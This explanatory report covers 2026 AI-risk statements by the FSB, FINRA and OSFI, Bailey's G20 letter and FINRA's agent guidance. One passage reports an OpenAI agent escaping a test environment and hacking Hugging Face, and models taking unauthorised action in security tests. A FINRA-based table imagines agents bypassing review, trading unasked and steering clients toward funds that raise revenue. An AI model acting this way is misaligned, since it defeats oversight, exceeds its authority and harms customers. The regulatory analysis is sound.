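# What FINRA, OSFI and the Financial Stability Board said about AI risk in 2026

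## Who are the FSB, FINRA and OSFI, and what is each responsible for?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbroking firms in the United States, and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks, insurers and pension plans in Canada. FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned the G20 group of large economies about the most capable AI models in a letter dated 28 August 2026, which the FSB published on 31 August. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, a trade-press article published by InvestmentNews on 31 August 2026, grouped the letter with earlier FINRA and OSFI documents and reported that all three bodies had flagged AI as a threat to financial stability.

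Of the three, only the FSB has as its main job financial stability, which is the ability of the financial system as a whole to keep making payments, lending and trading through a shock.

### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB was set up in response to the financial crisis of 2007–9. After the G20's London summit in April 2009, it replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had created ten years earlier. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) says the FSB received an expanded mandate.

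The FSB's members are public authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the committees that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets (FSB, 2026). Canada has three seats, held by its finance department, its central bank and OSFI, according to the member list attached to the FSB's Articles of Association (FSB, 2025). The United States also has three, held by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. FINRA is not a member.

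Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB assesses weaknesses in the global financial system, helps authorities share information and checks whether countries carry out the reforms they agreed to. It does this from a "macroprudential perspective", which means looking at the system as a whole.

The FSB cannot compel anyone to act. Its Charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Under its Articles, FSB decisions do not bind members, who can recuse themselves from work that conflicts with their own law and can leave at any time. The Plenary, in which all members sit, decides by consensus, so in principle one objecting member can hold up a decision. The FSB relies on peer pressure instead of legal power. Members commit to implementing international standards and to undergoing periodic reviews by one another, and the FSB reports on how well they keep to those commitments.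 A policy it favours applies to banks only when a national legislature or regulator adopts it.

The FSB answers to the G20 and reports regularly to its finance ministers, central bank governors and heads of government. The FSB's chair, Bailey, is also Governor of the Bank of England. The Articles allow a chair to hold a second post like this, but under the Charter his duty as chair is entirely to the FSB and its members. His letter to the G20 is therefore an FSB document, not a statement of British policy.

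### FINRA

FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* describes it as a private, not-for-profit membership organisation that federal law makes responsible for supervising its members. Congress authorised it, according to FINRA's *Media Kit*, but it is not a government agency. Its members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. FINRA counted 3,184 of them in 2025, most of them small, with 639,723 registered representatives, the individuals licensed to deal with the firms' clients.

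This arrangement is usually called a self-regulatory organisation. The industry pays most of the cost through fees and helps shape the rules, though most board members must come from outside the industry. FINRA writes rules for member firms, examines them, monitors trading and enforces its own rules and federal securities law, according to its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024).

FINRA has used those powers against Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* describes. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and traded without authorisation. It ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, and FINRA's internal appeals body later expelled the firm from membership. When FINRA also tried to expel Alpine through a faster procedure, a federal appeals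 court held in November 2024 that it could not do so without prior review by the SEC, and FINRA changed its rules to match.

FINRA answers to the SEC, which reviews and approves its rules, usually after a public comment period, and regularly examines the organisation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington rejected Alpine's argument that FINRA was in substance a government agency with unconstitutionally appointed officers, and held that it is a private entity subordinate to the SEC. FINRA has authority only over its member firms and the people who work for them, so it cannot give orders to a cloud company or an AI developer.

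### OSFI

OSFI is a Canadian government office. Parliament created it by statute in 1987, according to OSFI's *Additional Corporate Information for the 2021-22 Departmental Results Report*. OSFI says it is responsible for more than 400 financial institutions and 1,200 private pension plans. The institutions include every bank in Canada, federally incorporated trust and loan companies, and insurers. They are called federally regulated financial institutions in Canadian documents.

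OSFI is a prudential supervisor, so its main concern is whether an institution is sound enough to keep its promises to depositors and policyholders. FINRA also checks that brokers hold enough capital, but much more of its work concerns how firms treat customers and behave in the market. Section 4 of the *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act*, in Justice Canada's consolidated text, requires OSFI to determine whether institutions are in sound financial condition, comply with the law, and have adequate protection against threats to their integrity or security. OSFI must also take into account that institutions need to compete and take reasonable risks, and that some of them can fail.

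OSFI has the strongest tools of the three bodies. Its *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)* lists them for banks and similar lenders. The Superintendent, who heads OSFI, can remove an institution's unsuitable directors, order it to raise more capital, and issue a "direction of compliance" that tells it to stop an unsafe practice and repair the damage. OSFI can also impose fines for breaches of specific provisions. In the worst cases, the Superintendent can take control of the institution, but the Minister of Finance must first agree that this is consistent with the public good.

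OSFI rates each institution's risk on an eight-point scale, where 1 to 4 is normal. At 5, the institution enters the first of four intervention stages, and OSFI writes to its chief executive and board, charges it an extra fee and asks for information more often. Even then, OSFI typically prefers what it calls moral suasion, or pressure based on its authority and its relationship with the institution, to formal orders.

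The Minister of Finance presides over OSFI, which reports to Parliament through the Minister. The Superintendent still has considerable independence. He or she serves a seven-year term, can be removed only for cause and, according to an OSFI briefing guide, has full discretion over every statutory power except taking control of an institution. Fees from the supervised institutions and pension plans cover more than 99% of OSFI's costs. The Superintendent also chairs a committee through which OSFI exchanges supervisory information with the central bank, the deposit insurer, the finance department, the anti-money-laundering agency and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada. OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency co-wrote a report about AI that the August 2026 article cited.

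### One firm and the whole system

Firm-level supervision means checking that each institution is sound and follows the rules. It can miss systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until it impairs the whole financial system, because a practice can be safe for one firm but dangerous when every firm adopts it.

OSFI's Annual Risk Outlook for 2026–27 describes a sequence in which losses on lending to investment funds force institutions to tighten credit terms, and the tightening amplifies stress across the system. Suppose markets begin to fall and a bank asks a fund it has lent to for more collateral. If every lender does the same in the same week, the funds must sell assets to raise cash. The sales push prices down further, and each lender's collateral ends up worth less than it was before anyone acted. An examiner who visited the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each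 bank's request was prudent on its own.

The FSB exists to look for weaknesses shared across firms. FINRA mostly works firm by firm, although its staff do notice shared weaknesses. In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, FINRA (2025) observed that a cyberattack or outage at a single technology supplier could affect many of its members.

OSFI does both kinds of work, but its legal mandate covers the wider system only as it affects the institutions OSFI supervises. The Act charges it with monitoring "system-wide or sectoral events" that may harm the financial condition of financial institutions. Within that limit, it has tools aimed at more than one firm at a time. One is the Domestic Stability Buffer, an extra layer of capital for the largest banks, which OSFI calls a key tool for keeping the financial system strong. In 2025, OSFI also began to limit the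 share of each lender's new uninsured mortgages that exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. It was worried about a build-up of these loans across the country while interest rates were low, even though any one of them may be sound.

This division of labour matters for AI because many institutions may depend on the same few models and suppliers. None of the three bodies has direct authority over the companies that build the models. The FSB can urge governments to act, and OSFI can work through the institutions it supervises. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 bulletin, suggests that institutions require their suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI.

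### Which documents carry legal force

None of the three bodies' AI documents discussed here is law. The binding requirements are in US securities law, FINRA's rulebook, Canada's financial statutes, and the orders that OSFI can issue under those statutes.

OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices* says that guidelines are not laws but that institutions are expected to follow them. OSFI usually consults the industry before issuing a guideline, and its supervisors then use it to judge how well an institution manages risk. A bank that ignores a guideline can expect closer scrutiny, and OSFI can use the formal powers described above if its concerns go unanswered. The guideline most relevant to AI is E-23, on the management of models, which the law firm BLG (2025) reports will take effect on 1 May 2027.

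A bulletin is weaker. OSFI issued two on AI in the spring and summer of 2026, the second of them on 13 July, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*. Both offer "sound practices" that institutions "can consider", and both tie those practices to guidelines already in existence: B-13 on technology and cyber risk, E-21 on operational resilience and B-10 on outside suppliers. The choice of verb is worth watching. Where the April bulletin, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has "we expect", the expectation comes from one of those guidelines. Where it has "can consider", the institution may choose another way. (OSFI also has a faster instrument, the regulatory notice, which sets clear but temporary expectations without consultation. FINRA uses the same name for its own numbered notices, which include reminders to member firms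 of their existing duties.)

Once a year OSFI publishes a risk outlook, in which it describes the dangers it sees, ranks the main ones and tells institutions what its supervisors will examine. The outlook imposes no duties on those institutions.

FINRA's annual oversight report collects findings from recent examinations and practices that FINRA has seen work well. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements or new interpretations of existing ones, but the rules cited in each chapter are binding. The main rule in the generative AI chapter is Rule 3110, which requires every member firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, whatever technology it uses.

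Bailey's letter to the G20 has no legal force, since even formal decisions of the FSB's Plenary are not legally binding. The letter matters because its readers include finance ministers, who can propose laws, and central bank governors, many of whom also supervise banks.

### The AI terms in these documents

Generative AI produces text, code, images or audio in response to a request. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks on a user's behalf with limited human direction. For example, a generative model might draft a payment instruction, and an agent could then send it. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. OSFI's example in April 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find software flaws, link them together and write the code to exploit them.

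The categories overlap, because a frontier model is usually generative and can run as an agent, but they raise different concerns. A bank or broker takes on most of the risks of generative AI and agents when it decides to use them, and its supervisor can ask how it made that decision. An attacker with access to frontier AI can harm an institution that has never bought any.

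## Did FINRA and OSFI issue new AI warnings in August 2026?

The InvestmentNews article of 31 August contains no August warning from FINRA or OSFI. Of its three main sources, only Bailey's letter to the G20 was new. The FINRA report was almost nine months old and the OSFI report almost two years old.

The three documents are also separate. The only joint one is the Canadian report, which OSFI wrote with the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada. InvestmentNews did not claim that the FSB, FINRA and OSFI had issued a joint statement, but someone who read only the headline and the line beneath it could easily think so.

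Wealth Professional, a Canadian trade publication, republished the InvestmentNews article under the same headline, with most of the same text in a different order. It moved the Canadian report up, to just after a quotation from Bailey's letter and before the explanation of the FSB's concerns. That gave Canadian readers even more reason to think that OSFI had spoken alongside Bailey. Because the two articles are versions of the same account, neither confirms the other.

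### How old the sources were

Bailey's letter was current. The FSB published it on the first day of a two-day meeting of the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, according to its introduction to the letter (FSB, 2026).

FINRA released its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report on 9 December 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). InvestmentNews dated the report to January 2026, even though its own article, *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (2025), appeared on the day of the release. The mistake may come from the "2026" in the report's title or from FINRA's usual timetable. FINRA said in its news release that it was publishing earlier than usual because member firms relied on the report for their annual compliance planning.

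InvestmentNews gave no date for the Canadian report. The Canadian government's publications catalogue lists OSFI (2024) as the issuing body and dates the report 24 September 2024, with a modification on 16 October. The contents fit that date. OSFI and the consumer agency refer to Gary Gensler as chair of the SEC, a post he left in January 2025, and say institutions are waiting for the final version of guideline E-23, which OSFI has since issued.

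InvestmentNews reported, without dating the forecast, that 70% of Canadian financial institutions were projected to be using AI by 2026. The figure comes from a voluntary questionnaire that OSFI and the consumer agency sent out in December 2023, asking institutions about their plans for the next three years. By the time the article appeared, the forecast was old and 2026 was already two-thirds over.

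### Who raised each concern

InvestmentNews's subheading attributed the regulators' alarm to stretched valuations, rising retail leverage and cyber vulnerabilities. Retail leverage is individual investors' use of borrowed money or derivatives to hold larger positions than their own funds would allow. The three sources support these concerns unevenly.

| Concern | FSB letter, August 2026 | FINRA report, December 2025 | Canadian report, September 2024 |
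|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched valuations | Yes | Not in the passages cited | No |
| Rising retail leverage | Yes | Not in the passages cited | No |
| Cyber vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, but not in the passages cited | Yes |

In the material that InvestmentNews used, only the FSB raised concerns about valuations and retail leverage. The FSB's press release (2026) reported Bailey's concern about stretched valuations, particularly of AI-related investments, and about growing leverage in bond and equity markets. The release does not single out individual investors, but in his letter Bailey pointed to retail investors who follow similar momentum-driven strategies and to leveraged exchange-traded funds, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. These funds aim to deliver a multiple of an index's or share's daily return, such as two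 or three times.

FINRA raised neither concern in the passages InvestmentNews drew on, which cover generative AI and communications with customers. It did mention margin, which is money that brokers lend to customers to buy securities, in a finding about mobile apps. There, FINRA criticised firms that had not clearly disclosed the risks of complex products and strategies, such as options trading, margin and crypto assets. It did not suggest that borrowing had grown or that it endangered the market.

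The Canadian report does not discuss asset valuations, margin or borrowing to invest. It uses "leverage" only to mean "make use of", as in criminals leveraging generative AI. OSFI and the consumer agency did warn about the effect of AI trading on markets. Firms that adopt AI might all buy or sell at the same time, and feedback loops between trading models could make prices swing faster. Bailey's concern about valuations is different, because a fall in the price of AI companies could cause damage even if no trader used AI.

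Cyber risk is the most widely supported of the three concerns. Bailey called it the most immediate concern from frontier AI for the financial system. OSFI and the consumer agency had warned in 2024 that generative AI makes attacks easier and cheaper. FINRA described criminals who use generative AI to imitate customers' voices and faces, and to write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. InvestmentNews did not cite those passages. Its article used FINRA's material on data quality, bias and the supervision of communications, and none of the three concerns beneath the headline comes from that material.

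The broader claim that each body had flagged AI as a threat to financial stability is fair for the FSB and OSFI. In their 2024 report, OSFI and the consumer agency wrote that the spread of AI "can introduce new risks to financial stability", and also used the word "systemic".

FINRA's chapter on generative AI does not match the claim, made at the start of the InvestmentNews article, that regulators saw AI as a structural threat to markets and not just as a compliance challenge for individual firms. The closest the chapter comes is a list of ways AI agents could harm "investors, firms or the markets". The report was meant to help individual firms with compliance. In the news release, FINRA official Greg Ruppert said the goal was to help firms "build stronger compliance programs and more resilient operations".

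### Where the wording is stronger than the sources

The largest discrepancy is that InvestmentNews presented an existing obligation as a new one. It wrote that FINRA was "requiring" firms to supervise AI-enabled interactions as rigorously as any other dealings with clients. FINRA's report creates no new requirements, and its passage on AI communications appears in a list of effective practices that firms may choose to adopt. But FINRA's existing rules already require a broker that offers customers a chatbot to supervise it and keep records of the chats.

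InvestmentNews also wrote that FINRA "explicitly warns" against relying on limited or outdated datasets, which can skew the output of client-facing tools. FINRA instead defines bias as output that is skewed or incorrect because of a model's design, or because its data is limited, inaccurate or out of date. It lists bias among the risks that firms may want to identify and reduce, and does not mention client-facing tools at that point.

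InvestmentNews's account of the Canadian report is more accurate. The figures it cites on AI adoption are all in the report, as are the International Monetary Fund's estimates of the effect on jobs and the cost of cyberattacks, and the finding that 91% of financial institutions worldwide were rethinking voice verification. But InvestmentNews described a global IT outage in July 2024, with estimated losses of $5.4 billion, as a case study in the report. OSFI and the consumer agency mentioned the outage in only one sentence, to illustrate the danger of depending on a few large technology firms, and did not attribute it to AI.

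InvestmentNews also reported a warning that the sector could not treat managing AI risks as optional, even at institutions that had not adopted AI. OSFI and the consumer agency did write that institutions need to actively manage gaps in their defences. But they used milder language for institutions that do not use AI, writing that these "should still consider" updating their risk frameworks, training or governance. They added that the practices in the report were not meant as guidance.

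InvestmentNews's account of Bailey's letter is the most accurate part of its article. The sentence it quoted about frontier AI and cyber risk matches the FSB's own summary almost word for word. InvestmentNews changed his emphasis slightly by calling the lack of national protocols for advanced models his most urgent concern, while Bailey used "most immediate" for cyber risk. The difference is small, since the FSB reports that he also called on countries to support safe model release "as a priority".

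### What OSFI and FINRA did publish in 2026

InvestmentNews links to its sources, so readers can find the older documents themselves. It left out OSFI's April 2026 bulletin on frontier AI, which would have helped its case. In the bulletin, OSFI warned that frontier AI, the same technology that worried Bailey, accelerates existing risks to individual institutions and to "the broader financial ecosystem". Wealth Professional cited the bulletin alongside Bailey's letter in its own article that week.

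Publications by the three bodies in July and August 2026 include:

- July: FINRA (2026) published its annual financial report for 2025, an account of its own revenues, expenses and reserves.
- 13 July: OSFI published its bulletin on generative and agentic AI, according to McCarthy Tétrault.
- 31 August: the FSB published Bailey's letter.

OSFI's July bulletin came seven weeks before the FSB released the letter, and press questions may have influenced its timing. OSFI posted the bulletin on a Monday, and Reuters had sent the regulator questions the week before, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. OSFI told Reuters that it was focused on how institutions manage the risks of using AI, not on the technology itself.

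## What did the FSB chair tell the G20?

Bailey told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that markets were vulnerable to a sharp fall, and that the most capable AI models could make cyber attacks faster and cheaper. He asked governments to prepare for the release of such models, and financial firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once.

The FSB chair sent a two-page letter to ministers and governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. It begins with familiar financial risks, and most of the rest is about the use of AI models in cyber attacks, as SiliconANGLE reported.

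### The financial risks

The letter starts with the conflict in the Middle East, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Bailey wrote that the financial system had withstood the economic shock, but energy costs were still pushing up inflation, borrowing had become more expensive and prices were swinging again in several markets. He then described the weaknesses that another shock could expose.

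He began with government debt. Governments were selling large amounts of shorter-term bonds, which they have to refinance sooner, so a rise in interest rates affects their budgets sooner. Some of the investors who trade these bonds were also using more borrowed money.

Bailey then discussed private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. He was concerned about its links to the rest of the financial system and about how little outsiders can see of it. He also pointed to liquidity mismatches, which arise when investors can ask for their money back sooner than a fund can recover it from borrowers.

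Bailey was also concerned about high asset prices, especially for AI-related investments, and linked them to investors' growing use of leverage. Leverage can "intensify declines when sentiment turns, as recent weeks have demonstrated", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Wolf Street's *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Government Debt* (2026). He mentioned hedge funds as well as the leveraged funds and momentum-driven investors already described.

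Bailey argued that leverage had grown while prices were high and a few companies dominated the market. Some of those companies also invest in one another. Regulation Tomorrow reports that he paid particular attention to links between AI companies and hyperscalers, the few very large companies that rent out cloud computing. A hyperscaler might buy a stake in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money renting the hyperscaler's computers. If the developer fails, the hyperscaler loses both an investment and a customer.

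Bailey called the overall danger a "potentially disorderly correction", meaning a fall in prices fast enough to cause forced selling and strain markets. He warned that it could spread across borders, and that one large shock or several smaller ones could trigger many of these weaknesses at once.

### Frontier AI and the "most immediate concern"

Bailey wrote that frontier models were showing more sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving, as well as "threat capabilities". According to the FSB press release, "the most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk".

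The safer reading of the ranking is that Bailey put cyber risk first among the dangers that frontier AI creates. In the press release, the ranking directly follows the sentence about what frontier models can do, and nothing there compares cyber risk with the dangers in the bond market. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, took it to mean the most immediate concern facing the global financial system, which would put cyber risk ahead of government debt and a market crash. The letter's version gives that reading some support because it opens with "For the financial system", according to Wealth Professional.

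Bailey's reason was that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Many targets are safe today only because the skilled labour needed to attack them costs more than the attack is worth. A model that does the work cheaply removes that protection. Bailey thought the result could damage confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on the same few technology suppliers.

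The letter refers to "recent developments" without naming them. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Martin also reports that security tests at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had led models to take unauthorised action against outside systems. These incidents are the obvious background to the letter, but Bailey did not directly address the Hugging Face case, as Fitzgerald points out in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026).

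### What Bailey asked of governments

Bailey wrote that many countries "do not have the protocols in place" to control how developers build and release the most advanced models. He said this increased risks "for the financial sector and beyond". He added that steps to support safe and responsible release worldwide "should in my view be a priority" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

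"In my view" presents the request as Bailey's own judgement. It does not commit the FSB's members.

Neither the press release nor the FSB's summary of the letter explains what a protocol should contain. A government could respond by requiring tests before release, by giving banks and software companies early access so that they can fix flaws first, or just by agreeing whom to warn. Those options would place very different burdens on AI developers. Finance ministers and central bankers rarely run AI policy, so most would need to persuade colleagues in other departments.

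Bailey wanted countries to act together because "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", he wrote, according to Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. Vasques quotes a further argument, that differences between countries in law, cyber capability and capacity to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". A bank in a well-prepared country can still lose a service it needs if its supplier operates from a badly prepared one.

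### What he asked of financial firms

Bailey's requests to firms were more specific. He told them and the authorities to expect "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". Patching means installing software updates that close known security flaws. If AI helps attackers find flaws sooner, a bank has less time to install each update.

Installing updates quickly is risky because an update can break the system it was meant to protect, so banks normally test updates first. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports that Bailey warned of operational risks if testing, change management and recovery processes could not keep up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had given a similar warning, according to Martin.

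Bailey also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal" after a serious attack, which means reinstalling everything on empty machines, including the operating system. This is slow, but after a deep intrusion a firm may not be able to trust any software left on its computers. The backups must also be out of the attacker's reach, and CeFPro Connect reports that the letter urged institutions to consider keeping backup systems disconnected.

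His other requests were that firms make sure their critical technology providers are resilient and prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Such disruption is harder to handle than the failure of one bank's systems. A bank whose own systems fail may be able to route payments through another bank or switch suppliers, but neither helps if the other bank is also down and the alternative supplier uses the same cloud.

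Bailey promised much less on the FSB's behalf. The FSB said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". Its press release set no deadline and announced no report on frontier AI. The caution is understandable given the FSB's limited powers, but it left no one responsible for the most novel request in the letter.

### What was new in the letter

Bailey's letter of October 2025 was mainly about international cooperation. According to the FSB, he called on countries to carry out the standards they had already agreed to, and said the FSB would strengthen its monitoring of risks while moving away from developing new policy. His examples of emerging risks were private finance, geopolitical tension and stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. According to City AM's article *Andrew Bailey*, he also warned about AI, which was not one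 of those three examples.

The war in the Middle East dominated Bailey's message to the G20 in April 2026. He asked for closer monitoring of government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit, and the FSB said its report on private credit would follow shortly. In August he again raised all three subjects and the concern that several weaknesses could emerge together. Frontier AI was not among the April priorities.

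Bailey had already raised concerns about leverage in a November 2025 letter to the G20's leaders, which the Financial Stability Board published. In it, he wrote about investors other than banks using borrowed money to trade government bonds. By August 2026 he was also worried about leverage in stock markets, and about the combination of borrowing with optimism over AI.

Banks' dependence on technology suppliers was also an existing concern. The FSB reported that members had noted at a meeting in November 2025 that disruption at a key supplier could affect the whole system.

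The prominence of frontier AI was new, as was the request that governments manage the release of models. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* called the focus on AI a departure from his previous two letters. The timing fits events outside finance. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April, the month of Bailey's earlier letter, and the Hugging Face incident followed in July.

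### How G20 ministers responded

The ministers did not take up the request about model release. The meeting ended without a joint statement because China objected to parts of the text. Instead, the United States, as host, issued the *G20 Chair’s Statement* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) with the agreement of every other member present.

China's objections concerned the Strait of Hormuz and ongoing wars, trade imbalances, and the restructuring of government debt (Brown, 2026, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*). China did not object to any of the paragraphs on AI.

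Those paragraphs are mostly optimistic. The ministers welcomed investment in AI and computing as a way to raise productivity, and wrote that economies that adopt the technology responsibly will probably lead global growth. They recognised "the importance of addressing risks", including those to the financial sector. They wrote about using AI to strengthen cyber defences, while Bailey had concentrated on how it could help attackers. The statement does not mention frontier models, protocols for their release, stretched valuations or leverage in equity markets.

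This silence is only weak evidence that the ministers disagreed with Bailey. Officials usually negotiate such statements over several weeks, and his letter is dated three days before the meeting began.

A separate group of G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the next day and adopted nine objectives on AI. The G20 (2026) text covers training, education and help for workers. It mentions "secure AI adoption" but contains no commitment on releasing models.

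The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the control of AI at the closing press conference in Asheville. He said that President Trump and China's President Xi would discuss AI policy later in September, and that more guardrails were needed to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*). Bessent was concerned about who can build a powerful model. Bailey's request also covers what established companies do with their models, and he wanted many countries to act, not only the two largest AI powers.

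The ministers gave clearer support to another FSB paper, a draft on how financial institutions should adopt AI. They said they looked forward to the final version.

### The FSB's guidance on adopting AI

That paper came out of a longer series of FSB reports. In November 2024, the FSB identified four main ways in which AI could make the financial system more fragile:

- Many firms could come to depend on the same few suppliers.
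- Firms using similar models could trade in the same direction.
- AI could make cyber attacks more frequent or more damaging.
- Poor models, data or governance could lead firms into bad decisions.

Much of what Bailey wrote in August 2026 was already in the first and third points. In October 2025, the FSB followed with a report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI in finance. It found that most authorities were at an early stage, and that data gaps and a lack of common definitions made comparison difficult.

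In June 2026, the FSB moved from monitoring to advice and published 12 draft "sound practices" for consultation. According to slides for the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the first four cover the governance of AI across an organisation, and the other eight cover the life cycle of an AI system. The practices are mainly for boards and senior managers. The FSB said it did not intend them as an international standard.

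The FSB's draft sound practices may still affect how supervisors judge firms. The law firm Skadden expected this in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), and advised institutions to compare their arrangements with the draft, keep a central inventory of their AI systems and manage suppliers more closely.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. The biggest reported changes concern AI agents. Reuters reports that the FSB called for closer human oversight where the risks are higher and said firms should set clear triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval. A bank might let an agent prepare any payment but require approval before it sends a large one or pays a new recipient.

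The FSB also removed a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who relied on the comparison with employees could be misled, because an agent told to clear a backlog of customer complaints might close them all unread, which an employee would know not to do. According to Reuters, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring.

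### Follow-up on frontier AI

The final practices are advice for financial institutions on the AI they use themselves, so they do not address Bailey's request to governments for protocols on the release of new models.

Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before its finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. He again listed AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. The press release, reproduced in Basar (2026), *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, says that safe adoption of AI "across the financial system" will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. It does not repeat the August call for safe model release.

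The FSB did some work on the other half of the August letter, the ability to withstand disruption. Its press page lists a roundtable, held before the October reports, on how public authorities and private companies can prepare together for major operational failures. The page lists no report or principles on frontier AI among the announcements that followed. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

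## What has FINRA said about AI?

FINRA's fullest statement on AI is a five-page section of its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, released in December 2025. In it, FINRA tells member firms that its existing rules cover generative AI, describes how firms use it and lists the risks. According to Debevoise, the section greatly expands on the previous year's and discusses AI agents for the first time. In 2026, FINRA also published a post about agents, an explainer on one kind of attack against AI systems and a series of cyber alerts.

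### Existing rules apply to AI

FINRA intends its rules to be "technologically neutral", so a rule that covers an email typed by a broker also covers one written by a model. FINRA says generative AI can raise questions under its rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing. It advises firms to work out how they will comply before they test a tool. A trial that uses real customer data can expose that data before the tool launches.

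Under Rule 3110, FINRA's supervision rule, a firm has to supervise employees who use AI. It may also use AI to do the supervising, such as a model that scans brokers' emails for signs of misconduct. If it does, FINRA suggests that the firm's policies address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A model that rarely recognises complaints written in Spanish, for example, would leave a gap in the firm's supervision.

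### How brokers use generative AI, and what can go wrong

FINRA sorts member firms' common uses of AI into 14 types, including translation, coding, drafting and financial modelling. The most common is summarising long texts and extracting information from them, such as the fees in a 200-page fund document. Firms have started mainly with internal work, where they hope to save time.

FINRA warns about hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a model presents as fact. Even in an internal summary, a model might misstate a rule or give the wrong figure for a client's holdings, and an employee might act on the error. FINRA's other main concern is bias, including bias from outdated training data. For instance, a model trained on data from years of near-zero interest rates could misjudge which bonds are risky today.

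Before a firm adopts a tool, FINRA suggests a formal review by both business and technology experts, along with tests of privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. Once the tool is running, the firm can monitor prompts and responses, store them in logs, record which version of the model it used and when, and have people check the output for errors and bias. A supplier can change its model at any time, so a firm investigating a complaint about a chatbot's answer needs the version record to find out which model produced it.

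FINRA does not say how many outputs a person should check or how often.

### What an AI agent could do wrong at a brokerage

FINRA lists seven risks from AI agents. It does not match them to particular rules, but an example shows which duties are involved.

Suppose a brokerage gives an AI agent access to its customer records and email system. A customer's bond is about to mature, and a broker asks the agent to draft a recommendation for reinvesting the money. The agent chooses a fund and writes the email, which the broker is supposed to read before it goes out.

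| Risk on FINRA's list | What goes wrong | Duty most directly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent sends the email before the broker has read it. | Supervision, under Rule 3110 |
| Scope and authority | The agent also buys the fund, which nobody asked it to do. | The duty not to trade without the customer's authority |
| Auditability and transparency | The customer complains, and the firm cannot reconstruct why the agent chose this fund. | Supervision and recordkeeping |
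| Data sensitivity | The email reveals another customer's holdings. | Regulation S-P, the SEC's rule on protecting customer information |
| Domain knowledge | The agent overlooks a charge for early withdrawal, and the customer needs the money within a year. | Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that recommendations must serve the retail customer's best interest |
| Rewards and reinforcement | The developers rewarded the agent for raising revenue, so it prefers funds that pay the firm more. | Regulation Best Interest, including its requirements on conflicts of interest |
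| General risks of generative AI | The agent invents a strong past return for the fund. | The rule that communications must be fair and not misleading |

A single bad email would breach some of these duties more readily than others. Regulation Best Interest applies to each recommendation, so one poorly chosen fund can be enough to breach it. Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed supervisory system. A firm with a sound system might still miss one email, but a hundred unread emails would suggest that it had no working system. The recordkeeping rules plainly cover the email, but it is less clear that they cover every intermediate step the agent took. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but does not say that the law requires a record of each one.

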